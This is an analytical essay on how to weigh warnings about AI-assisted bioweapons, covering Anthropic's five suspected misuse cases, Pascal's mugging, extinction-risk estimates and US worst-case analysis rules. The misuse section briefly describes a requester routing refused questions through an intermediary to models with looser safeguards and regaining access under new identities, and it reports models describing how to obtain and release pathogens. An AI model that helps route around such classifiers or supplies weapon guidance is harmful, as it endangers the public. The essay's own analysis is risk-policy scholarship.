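Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, rejects two extreme views in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). In the first, a superhuman AI invents a virus that brings down civilisation. He says this fear has led people to justify proposals such as bombing data centres. In the second, designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best scientists can do. He thinks this view makes people complacent.

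To support his position, he notes that for one common task in protein design, the share of designs that work rose from about 1 in 1,000 in 2022 to half in 2025, so a small team can now make progress that was once out of its reach. Yet the AI-designed viruses that survived in the *Science* experiment were all at least 92% identical to a known virus, and turning a design into a live virus took much skilled manual work. He also cites the trial by Hong and colleagues as a sign that the laboratory work still needs trained people. People could make viruses before any of these tools existed. Almost 20 years ago, as a 19-year-old laboratory intern, he grew live poliovirus from DNA that had arrived in the post.

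Kaelber concludes that the near-term danger comes mainly from known viruses and altered versions of them, so the best defence is the ability to stop a pandemic of a known virus. He also wants sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records, because DNA is the only thing an attacker would buy that points to a particular virus. He doubts that slowing down the leading chatbots would help much, since the tools that matter most for designing viruses are specialised and far cheaper to develop.

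He gives no number for the chance of an attack, but he compares precautions by how much each would reduce it. Someone who argued only that an attack is possible would have no reason to prefer screening DNA to pausing chatbots, because an attack would remain possible after either.

People disagree widely about the result of the *Science* experiment, in which researchers built 285 designed viruses and 16 worked. Kaelber expects the proportion that work to rise, as it has for other design tasks. Guerra warns that a model that reliably produced working designs would save an attacker much time and effort. In *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, Wain-Hobson asks whether 16 working viruses and 269 failures should count as a success.

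Wain-Hobson was responding to Allison Berke of RAND, who answered "sure" when asked in July 2026 whether AI was capable of starting a pandemic. He pointed out that the model had learned from 14,266 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses. Far less data exists on how an animal virus adapts to spread between people. Betz's distinction applies to Berke's answer, which is easier to defend as a claim about what is possible than about what anyone can do now.

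### Five suspected cases

These warnings would be easier to judge if we knew how often people try to misuse AI in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) described activity the company had disrupted since December 2025, including five cases of suspected biological misuse.

The first case was a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the application described the researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The remaining cases were a grant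 application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and two projects on toxins.

Anthropic could not tell whether any of these people meant harm. Work on how viruses become dangerous can help scientists recognise a threatening strain in nature or develop a vaccine. The users had hidden their countries, but this is weak evidence of malice because Anthropic blocks access from some regions, and honest scientists there have to hide their location too. If 80% of malicious researchers and 40% of honest ones would do so, discovering the deception would raise the probability that a user was malicious from 1% to only about 2%.

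The company also reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 separate research efforts that worried it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. At that pace there would be about 425 a year, or fewer if some efforts last longer than a month. If 1 in 100 had a harmful purpose, there would be about four harmful efforts a year, and if 1 in 10,000 did, there would be about one every 23 years. The estimate can vary a hundredfold because we hardly know the proportion, even though we know the count fairly well.

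The five published cases cannot be used to estimate the proportion, because they were not a representative sample. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found and told readers that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases also fit Amodei's main argument poorly. That argument is about a disturbed loner whom AI turns into a virologist, but the people involved were working scientists. If the cases raise any estimate, it should be the one for laboratories and states, which Righetti left out of his model.

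The evidence on uplift is modest. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the bird flu researcher from using its more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given only limited help. The evidence on Δp is mixed. The classifier stopped the chikungunya request, but the request came through an intermediary service that could pass rejected questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. The operator later regained access under new identities.

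People also disagree about how far to trust warnings from inside the industry. Kaelber writes that people have received them as anything from prescient humility to a marketing stunt. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its report. It withheld the techniques involved and the names of the institutions and countries. Keeping the techniques secret is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the company's judgement that the work was suspicious.

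Anthropic banned the accounts. It erred on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. This sounds like a possibility argument, but it can be a reasonable bet. Suppose that banning an honest scientist costs $1 million in delayed research. Suppose also that a malicious project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic on the scale of Righetti's average, a loss of about $22 trillion, and that a ban stops only one such project in ten because the others find another model. A ban is worth its cost if the chance of malice exceeds

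$1 million ÷ ($22 trillion × 1/1,000 × 1/10) ≈ 1 in 2,200.

With a 1 in 100 chance of malice, the company should ban the account. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it should not.

### The warnings compared

| Warning | Probability of an attack | Loss | Action and cost | If an attack were 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | "Serious risk" over a few years, no figure | Millions of deaths or more | Classifiers, at close to 5% of the cost of answering users in some models; disclosure rules, then narrow laws | Classifiers may still be worthwhile; the case for further laws weakens |
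| Guerra | "Could", no figure | A pandemic | DNA screening, limits on data, faster outbreak response; some research slows down | Outbreak response stands; limits on data may not |
| Kaelber | No figure, but expects the work to get easier | An epidemic, probably of a known or altered virus | Pandemic defences and DNA screening; sellers and buyers of DNA bear some of the cost | Pandemic defences stand; screening depends on its cost |
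| Anthropic on the five cases | Could not determine intent | Severe, no figure | Bans; honest scientists may lose access | A ban may no longer be worthwhile |

The last column is a matter of judgement, because the speakers gave no number to reduce. If Guerra had a 1 in 100 annual chance of a pandemic in mind, limits on data might be worth considerable delays to research. If she had 1 in a million in mind, they might not be. A biologist who loses access to the data has no way to find out which she meant.

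Even so, these four warnings differ from Friedman's argument about smallpox. He refused to ask how likely an attack was, whereas each of them includes a reason to think one less likely: the impatience of disturbed loners, the limits of today's models, the failure of chatbots to help beginners, or the limited help that Claude gave. Apart from Amodei's appeal to the size of the loss, they are closer to expected-value arguments that don't give a probability than to possibility arguments.

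## Are AI-bio warnings a form of Pascal's mugging, as some critics say?

The term "Pascal's mugging" comes from a thought experiment about a mugger without a gun. Critics who apply it to a warning about AI and biological weapons mean that the warning is persuasive only because the imagined loss is enormous. On their view, the speaker could name any probability, however small, and multiplying it by that loss would still favour action.

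### The mugger's offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagined in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. With three arrows, the number is already a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion layers, and the fourth arrow makes it far larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if we multiply that number by any probability we could write down, the expected loss is still astronomical. Yudkowsky worried that a machine would act on this result, even though a person would laugh and walk on, and he had no satisfactory solution.

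Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers and with the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal tomorrow with a large profit. Pascal refuses even 2,000 times the contents of his wallet, because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is

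10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

for the price of one, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

However low a probability Pascal names, the mugger can make up for it simply by promising more. Pascal could defend himself by lowering the probability at least as fast as the promise grows, as his answer about the 20,000 livres suggests. He gives up that defence when he agrees to the same probability for every promise, "however extravagantly generous".

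### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that any rule we might use instead of expected value to avoid this result also has a serious drawback.

"A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. Each exchange looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

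A theory is *reckless* if it implies that every exchange in the series is worth making. On such a theory, we should give up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough prize. A theory is *timid* if it implies that one of the exchanges is not worth making, because at some point a slight fall in probability then outweighs any increase in the prize. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes the rankings inconsistent.

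The proof starts with a guaranteed prize. Unless the theory is timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slightly lower probability, so we can keep trading until the probability is as small as we like. If the theory's rankings are consistent, the last gamble is better than the original prize, so the theory is reckless. The proof doesn't require us to multiply probabilities by values.

Timid theories have strange consequences. Some put an upper limit on how much value there can be. If many good lives in distant galaxies had already brought the universe close to that limit, helping millions of poor people on Earth would add almost no value. Other timid theories ignore probabilities below some threshold, which makes the answer depend on how finely we divide the outcomes. "Ten happy years" covers countless slightly different decades, each of which may fall below the threshold. *Formal Decision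 Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds that we can stop using decision theory when it breaks down, as it does when values are huge. This is a sensible way to deal with the devil's offer, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics still has to judge whether the values are already too huge.

The dilemma also applies to losses. A reckless government would accept a guaranteed disaster to remove any chance, however small, of a sufficiently larger one. If AI-bio warnings depend on that kind of reasoning, the critics are right to compare them to Pascal's mugging.

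### Estimates that do not need a mugger

A mugger has to be able to raise the stakes without limit, and a pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive. With a world population of about 8 billion and Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, removing a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of killing everyone is worth

10⁻¹⁶ × 8 billion × $8.75 million = $7.

The calculation changes if we count people who would never be born. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) collects estimates of how many such people there could be, all made by philosophers who think that protecting the distant future is overwhelmingly important. The table applies Pascal's probability to three of these estimates.

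| People who count | Number of lives | Expected loss at 1 in 10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 0.0000008 lives |
| Future people, if humanity stays on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1 life |
| Future people across the solar system | 10²⁷ | 100 billion lives |
| Future people across the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁰ lives |

A government that maximised expected value would ignore the mugger in the first row, but in the last two rows it would let his probability override almost everything else.

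Righetti's estimates for AI belong in the first row. He puts the annual chance of an epidemic with AI at about 1%, which is a hundred trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger, and the experts in the 2025 survey gave similar probabilities. Someone who ignored every probability below 1 in 100,000 would still have to consider these estimates. Evidence that attackers are rarer could also undermine the case for an expensive safeguard, whereas the mugger can offset any lower probability by raising his offer.

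The probability that one person's contribution will prevent a catastrophe can be much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose a million people each lower the annual chance of an epidemic by one in a hundred million. Each of them will almost certainly make no difference, just as most voters don't change an election, but together they lower the chance by one percentage point. A government or AI company deciding on a safeguard for everybody should consider the total reduction.

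Larger losses can justify action at lower probabilities, even if future generations aren't counted. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue for spending more to prevent events that would kill at least 5 billion people. At Righetti's value per life, a $10 billion precaution would break even if it lowered the chance of such an event by about 1 in 4.4 million. People may reasonably doubt that anyone can estimate a probability this small, but it is still about 2 billion times the probability in Pascal's mugging.

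So the mugging charge is wrong about the main numerical estimates of AI-enabled epidemics. The estimates could still be badly mistaken for other reasons.

### When future generations carry the argument

The charge is more plausible against arguments about human extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), before the current generation of AI models existed. They supposed that $250 billion would bring the world's health systems up to international standards and maintain them for a century, and that this would lower the chance of extinction from disease by 1% of whatever it was. They then calculated

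cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of extinctions in a century, L the life-years that an extinction would destroy, and R the 1% reduction. For L they used 10¹⁶, which is roughly 10 billion people living for another million years.

There are no past human extinctions to count, so they estimated N in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one. The second started from the annual chance of a pandemic caused by research on dangerous pathogens and assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary". The third extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. In the data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks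 become about three times rarer each time the death toll grows tenfold. If that pattern held up to 5 billion deaths, about 1 attack in 70,000 would be that large.

| Basis for the probability | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year, future generations included | Cost per life-year, future benefits discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
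| Research on dangerous pathogens | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Rich countries often pay up to about $100,000 for a year of healthy life. With future generations included, the $250 billion buys years of life for far less than that in every row. With heavy discounting, which removes most of the value of distant generations, it meets that threshold only with the conference survey's estimate, the least reliable of the three.

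Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the near-term case holds if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 10,000 a year, but their own results imply a much lower threshold. At a 5% discount rate, a 2% chance per century gives a cost of $1,300 per life-year, so the cost reaches $100,000 per life-year when the chance falls to about 0.026% per century, or roughly 1 in 380,000 a year.

We can use their method to see how much the risk of extinction adds to Righetti's estimates. The 0.9 percentage points that AI adds to his annual chance of an epidemic, at 2.5 million deaths each, come to 22,500 expected deaths a year. If 1 in 10,000 of these epidemics led to extinction, the annual chance of extinction would rise by about 1 in 1.1 million, which adds 7,200 expected deaths a year among people now alive. This is about a third of the expected deaths from ordinary epidemics, so the case for safeguards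 hardly depends on extinction. But if we count 10¹⁶ future life-years, the expected loss from extinction is 9 billion life-years a year, about 8,000 times the loss from ordinary epidemics at 50 life-years per death. Even if only 1 in a million of these epidemics led to extinction, the expected loss from extinction would still be about 80 times as large.

This argument does depend on the probability of extinction, since it fails if that probability is low enough. In practice, though, people's estimates differ by factors of thousands, and the loss is so large that the argument holds across most of that range.

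### Is the future that long?

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes the value of L. Saving humanity from a virus gives it a million more years only if nothing else destroys it first. Many people who worry about extinction put the total risk this century near 20%. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, or 4 × 10¹² life-years. That is 1/2,500 of what Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed.

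Thorstad applies this correction to a programme that lowers biological risk for one century. The cost per life-year rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 using the estimate based on past attacks and wars, and to between $60,000 and $3.1 million using the one based on pathogen research. For the conference survey he gives $250 to $1,000, but he uses 0.5% as the lowest probability when the original figure is 0.05%. Correcting this raises the top of the range to $10,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100, so on his assumptions the programme is poor value for a donor under all three estimates, though a rich government might still find it worth funding under some of them.

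He also doubts that there will be 10 billion people in every century. Birth rates have fallen in most countries, and in one projection he cites, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles near 1.66 children per woman. At 100 years each, 30 billion lives come to 3 × 10¹² life-years, about the same as his estimate from background risk.

Oddly, Thorstad's correction weakens the argument of people who warn of many dangers at once. The higher their estimate of the total risk to humanity, the shorter the future they can expect, and the less valuable it is to remove any one danger.

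Defenders can reply that a constant 20% risk per century for thousands of centuries is also a bold assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity survives this century, then cuts its risks almost to zero and lasts a million years. The expected future is then at least 1% of 10¹⁶ life-years, or 10¹⁴, which is 25 times Thorstad's figure. Using the estimate based on past attacks and wars, the cost falls to between about $1,800 and $5,000 per life-year.

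This is a good reply, but it moves the argument closer to the mugging, because almost all the value now comes from a future we gave a 1% chance, a figure nobody can measure. The chance that the $250 billion both prevents an extinction and secures the long future is about 1 in 70 million at best. That is still more than 100 million times Pascal's probability, and unlike the mugger, the defender has evidence that diseases can kill on a large scale. Even so, someone who rejects reckless theories could reasonably refuse to base $250 billion of government spending on such a small chance.

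### Ord's 1 in 30

Toby Ord, who helped devise the formula for flawed arguments, gave a much higher estimate in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. An existential catastrophe can be extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

If Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is right, his argument is not a Pascal's mugging, because the probability is not tiny. Spread over 80 years, it is about 1 in 2,400 a year, more than enough to justify large precautions for the sake of people alive now. But his estimate is more than 200 times the highest one that Millett and Snyder-Beattie derived from past attacks and wars, and Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, could not find an argument in Ord's book that supports it.

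Ord describes experiments that made viruses more transmissible, and a series of escapes from laboratories. Thorstad answers that such accidents could cause a pandemic like that of 1918, which is far from the end of civilisation, and that the highest death toll modelled in the US government's long study of this research was 80 million. Ord also describes a Soviet programme that employed 9,000 scientists and stockpiled tons of smallpox. Thorstad objects that Ord leaves out how little it achieved, citing one expert's conclusion that it never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might build a pathogen capable of threatening everyone as a deterrent. Thorstad asks why they would, when they already have nuclear weapons they can aim.

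Ord and Thorstad also disagree about Aum Shinrikyo. Ord presents the sect as having wanted to destroy humanity, and asks what will happen when people like its members can create a pandemic. Thorstad denies that this was the sect's aim, and adds that a motive to destroy humanity would not show that anyone will have the means to do it.

Readers of Thorstad's essay found weaknesses in it. To argue that Ord's figure for natural pandemics is too high, Thorstad wrote that nobody believes that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. One reader pointed out that the right comparison is with 10,000 *different* natural pandemics, some of which might kill most of the people they infect. Another said that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that evidence about amateur biology in 2023 cannot show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Thorstad also claims that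 most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate, but quoting several sceptical experts does not establish what most experts think.

The reply about 2085 is the strongest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie make a similar point about their own low estimates, which are based on the past and so leave out the technology they feared most. This reply explains why the historical record can't refute a high estimate, but it gives no reason to choose 1 in 30 over 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000. Ord's figure is best read as one informed person's judgement. It has the form of an expected-value argument, but little of the evidence someone else would need to reach the same number.

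### Four different complaints

Thorstad objects that Ord's probability estimate is far too high, which is nearly the opposite of the mugging charge. Other well-known critics object to something other than the size of the probability.

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to get a probability: counting similar past cases, deriving it from a well-tested theory, or asking people for their judgement. They argue that the first two are unavailable for extinction caused by AI, and that judgement alone is not good enough to justify burdensome restrictions. Pointing out that an estimate is 1% rather than one in 10 quadrillion would not answer their objection, because they distrust the 1% estimate itself.

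Their objection applies only partly to AI-enabled epidemics. Degree statistics and laboratory trials can supply some of Righetti's factors, but his estimate of how many people would try to cause an epidemic is largely a judgement, and the objection is right about that factor. Anyone defending a policy that relies on the estimate has to show that the policy is justified across most of the estimate's plausible range, as it may be for a cheap classifier. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends making society more resilient. An early-warning system for outbreaks would meet that standard whatever the chance of an attack.

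Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to warnings that give no probability. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that people can imagine endless doomsday scenarios but have limited money and attention for them. This resembles Hansson's worry about a flood of possibilities. People who issue warnings can answer the objection by saying how likely the danger is and comparing it with other dangers. Righetti has done this, but Guerra has not. Pinker also argued that germs make poor weapons because they can infect the people who use them, so his case rests partly on the likelihood of an attack and not only on the missing probabilities.

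Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, and her colleagues published *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024. A person can hold the view in that title and still think the danger deserves attention, so it would be unfair to count them among people who dismiss it. The right response to hyperbole is a more careful account of who could do what with which tools.

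*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) questions the evidence that AI would help someone carry out a biological attack. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the available studies and found them "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency. They concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk, and called for better research on future ones. Only tests can settle whether such tools would help an attacker.

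Robert Wiblin, who hosts an interview programme, thinks the most reasonable objection to early warnings is that the real barrier is practical skill that nobody can look up. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of several later tests, tries to measure whether AI can supply some of that skill, often by showing the model an image along with a question. In 2025, o3 did very well on it. *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts the 2024 review with later New York Times reporting on transcripts in which publicly available models described how to buy genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it.

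Neither result shows that a beginner could follow the advice, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI helped beginners finish the work. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* adds that the developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, and that both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about the 2024 models has therefore held up fairly well. Their description of the research as nascent is now less accurate, and their review doesn't cover the 2026 models.

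These complaints differ, so an answer to one may not answer the others. If a trial next year found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, that would answer the doubts about uplift, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that nobody knows how many beginners would want to start an epidemic. A reliable count of would-be attackers would meet their objection but would not show that AI helps any of them. A well-supported estimate of a 1% annual chance of an epidemic would answer Pinker's objection, but it would give no reason to believe that extinction is likely.

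### Who confuses the two kinds of argument?

Defenders of AI-bio warnings sometimes say that critics mistake an expected-value argument for an argument from mere possibility, and some critics do. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an essay on Pascal's mugging, objects that people have begun to apply the name to "any argument involving low probabilities and huge stakes", a definition that would include the case for buying fire insurance. Critics make the same mistake when they apply the label to Righetti's estimates, or repeat Pinker's complaint about imagined scenarios as if nobody had given a number.

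Pointing out that a small chance of a huge loss can justify action doesn't answer the more careful critics, who don't deny it. Thorstad works through the expected values and disputes the inputs. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the probability because they understand that the argument depends on it. Peppin and colleagues reviewed experiments.

Advocates also cause some of the confusion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie begin their calculation by listing good reasons to think extinction from disease is unlikely, then reply that these "do not rule the possibility out entirely". A reader who stopped there would think they were arguing from mere possibility, though they go on to estimate the probability. Ord gives a probability of 1 in 30, but at a crucial point he asks what will happen when an apocalyptic group can create a pandemic, when he needed to estimate how likely that is. Amodei likewise moves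 from adding up the risk of an attack to the sheer size of the loss that mirror life could cause.

Advocates are most likely to be accused of Pascal's mugging when they answer criticism by falling back on ever smaller probabilities. Suppose an advocate begins with Ord's figure and a critic shows that the evidence for it is thin. The advocate replies that even 1 in 30,000 would be enough to justify action, given the stakes. Asked to defend that number, the advocate says that even one in a billion would be enough, because all future generations depend on it. This last argument may be valid for someone who accepts a reckless theory, but it uses none of the evidence about biology or AI that the advocate started with. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* takes this reasoning to its conclusion with a mugger who claims no magical powers and asks a man in a pub to buy him a drink. He relies only on plausible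 claims about humanity's long future and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect it.

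## What does each kind of argument owe its audience?

An advocate who keeps lowering their probability estimate but maintains the warning never says what evidence would make them withdraw it. People who have to pay for a precaution, or wait longer for a medicine because of it, can reasonably ask what that evidence would be. The other questions they should ask depend on the kind of argument, because expected-value and worst-case arguments go wrong in different ways.

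### What to ask of an expected-value argument

Anyone who makes an expected-value argument should give the probability with its range and its source, because the argument depends on those numbers. "About 1% a year" might come from an accident record or from a guess about how many people want to start an epidemic, and readers need to know which. The range matters because a precaution worth taking at 1% may not be worth taking at 0.01%. Peter Sandman (2004), a consultant who advised companies and governments on how to talk about danger, warns in *Worst Case Scenarios* that estimates of catastrophic risk tend to omit many of the ways things can go wrong. The range should allow for those omissions.

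An expected-value argument should state the size of the possible loss as well as the expected loss. Sandman compares two hypothetical sources of electricity. Solar panels kill 50 people a year through falls from roofs. A nuclear plant has a 1% chance of wiping out a town of 50,000 people within ten years. The expected toll is 50 deaths a year for both, but Sandman thinks any sane society would more readily accept the solar panels, because destroying a town is worse than the same number of scattered deaths. Some readers will disagree, but a reader who is told only that the expected toll is 50 deaths a year can't judge whether he is right.

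The audience also needs to know Δp, the amount by which the proposed action would reduce the probability. Sandman describes research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on choices like one between two vaccines. One vaccine gives perfect protection against one of two equally dangerous diseases, and the other is 50% effective against both. They prevent the same number of deaths, but people will pay substantially more for the first because it takes one worry away completely. A campaigner who implies that a law would end the danger of AI-assisted attacks benefits from the same preference. If attackers could still download an unprotected model, the campaigner should say how much danger would remain.

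An argument for a precaution should state its downsides alongside its benefits and say who would bear them. An AI company can pass the cost of a classifier on to its customers, but a biologist with no institution to vouch for her may lose access.

Finally, the author should say what evidence would change the recommendation. Stating the break-even probability is a convenient way to do this, because critics can then see how far they have to move the estimate.

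### What to ask of a possibility argument

An argument from possibility alone gives the audience no probability to weigh, so it should at least describe a specific route to the harm. Without that requirement, people can invent dangers without end. "AI could cause a pandemic" is too vague to check, but a biologist can check whether it makes sense to claim that an anonymous user could get help from AI with a failed laboratory step that they could not get elsewhere.

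The argument should also compare the danger with the dangers of the opposite choice, as Hansson's two tests require. Schneier gives the example of the decision to invade Iraq. Saddam Hussein might have weapons and use them if the United States did not invade, but an invasion might destabilise the Middle East. Mentioning only one of these possibilities could make the decision look easy.

The smallpox vaccination campaign of 2002 and 2003 also left out a possibility, in this case the attack itself. Sandman thinks American officials explained the vaccine's rare but serious side effects well to health care workers. But the workers generally heard little about the other worst case, a terrorist attack while they were unprotected. He believes this is partly why few volunteered.

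A possibility argument also needs a limit on the cost it can justify. Setting one has a useful side effect, because the limit implies a probability even if the speaker refuses to give one. Suppose a pandemic would kill a million people, a loss of $8.75 trillion at the value per life that Righetti uses. Someone willing to spend $100 million a year on a precaution is acting as if it lowers the annual probability by at least

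$100 million ÷ $8.75 trillion = 1 in 87,500.

Someone willing to spend $10 billion is acting as if the spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 875, and the audience can ask whether that is believable. If a speaker says that no price is too high, the implied reduction could be anything above zero.

The last requirement is a condition for ending the precaution. A catastrophe that is possible today will probably still be possible in 20 years, so the original reason for the precaution will never expire. The condition could be a date, a budget or a test result. Anthropic, for example, said that a test result might let it lift the stronger protections on Claude Opus 4.

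### What to ask of a threshold argument

A threshold is useful only if two people looking at the same evidence would usually agree on whether a model has crossed it. Its author should therefore define it clearly enough to cover doubtful cases. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a capability should say how large an effect it is trying to rule out.

The author should also explain why the threshold is where it is. If it is meant to limit risk, new evidence about attackers shows how far to move it. If it is there because some weapons are intolerable at any probability, the author should say so. Without a stated reason, nobody can tell whether a company that changes its threshold is correcting a mistake or making things easier for itself.

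Sandman suggests describing the steps that lead to a worst case and telling people which step has been reached. For bird flu in 2004, the steps included birds infecting people, then the virus spreading from person to person, then it spreading efficiently. An AI developer could similarly say that its models answer virologists' questions well but have not yet helped beginners finish laboratory work. The public would then know in advance which result to worry about.

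### When American law required a worst-case analysis

The United States government once wrote some of these duties into law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Under 1978 rules written by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, an agency that lacked information it needed had to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If it could not, and still wanted to proceed, it had to describe the worst case and give "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence" (reprinted in Council on Environmental Quality, 1986). For an oil port, the worst case might be a tanker spilling its whole cargo.

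So the rule always required agencies to comment on the likelihood of any worst case they presented. The rule's weakness was that it set no limit on how bad the scenario could be. Critics told the council that one can always make a worst case worse by adding another misfortune, and the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".

In 1983 the council tried to fix the rule with guidance that would have applied the requirement only to harms that reached some minimum probability. Critics objected that agencies would neglect improbable disasters, and the council withdrew the idea. A minimum probability would also have been hard to apply, because the rule was for cases in which information was missing.

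The council replaced the rule in 1986. An agency that could not obtain important information now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views, and evaluate the possible harm using methods that scientists generally accept. It still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, provided that the analysis was based on credible scientific evidence and not on "pure conjecture".

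Under the new rule, agencies selected dangers by the evidence for them instead of by their probability, which makes the rule a good model for warnings about AI and biology. The danger that a chatbot will help a trained person make a known virus would pass this test, because researchers can test parts of it. Mirror life might pass too, even though nobody has made any, since the council accepted theoretical approaches. A story in which a superhuman AI invents an unstoppable virus by unspecified means would probably fail. But passing shows only that a danger deserves analysis. Its probability could still be one in a million, and an agency would still have to decide whether it was worth paying to avoid.

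Many commenters on the change asked the council to define "credible scientific evidence". It declined to give a narrow definition because the rule covered a wide variety of government projects. That is a fair defence of a vague standard, but a weaker one for a company whose threshold covers only one kind of danger.

The change reached the U.S. Supreme Court in a dispute over a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. An appeals court had ruled that the Forest Service owed the public a worst-case analysis of the resort's effect on a mule deer herd, even though the council had dropped the requirement. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the justices unanimously disagreed. They held that the Act had never required such an analysis and that the council had good reason to replace the old rule, which could distort decisions by overemphasising highly speculative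 harms.

The Court added that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed — rather than unwise — agency action". The Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, as long as it had examined the consequences first. Someone who argues for a precaution has similar duties. They can meet all of them and still be wrong, but the audience will be better able to notice the mistake.

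The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew the federal rules effective 11 April 2025, and a second document with the same title confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. President Trump had revoked the 1977 order directing the council to write binding rules, and the council concluded that it probably had no authority to keep them without that order. Its reason had nothing to do with how agencies should analyse catastrophes. The Act remains in force, and many agencies have since revised their own procedures for following it.

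Agencies still have to deal with improbable disasters. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, describes two environmental groups' challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's finding that severe accidents at ageing reactors would have a "small" environmental impact. The Commission accepted that such an accident could have significant consequences, but thought it so unlikely that the "probability-weighted consequences" were low. This is an expected-value argument. Sandman's example shows why people living near a reactor may want to know more than that the impact is "small": a one in a million annual chance of $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of only $100,000 a year.

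### The Boston laboratory

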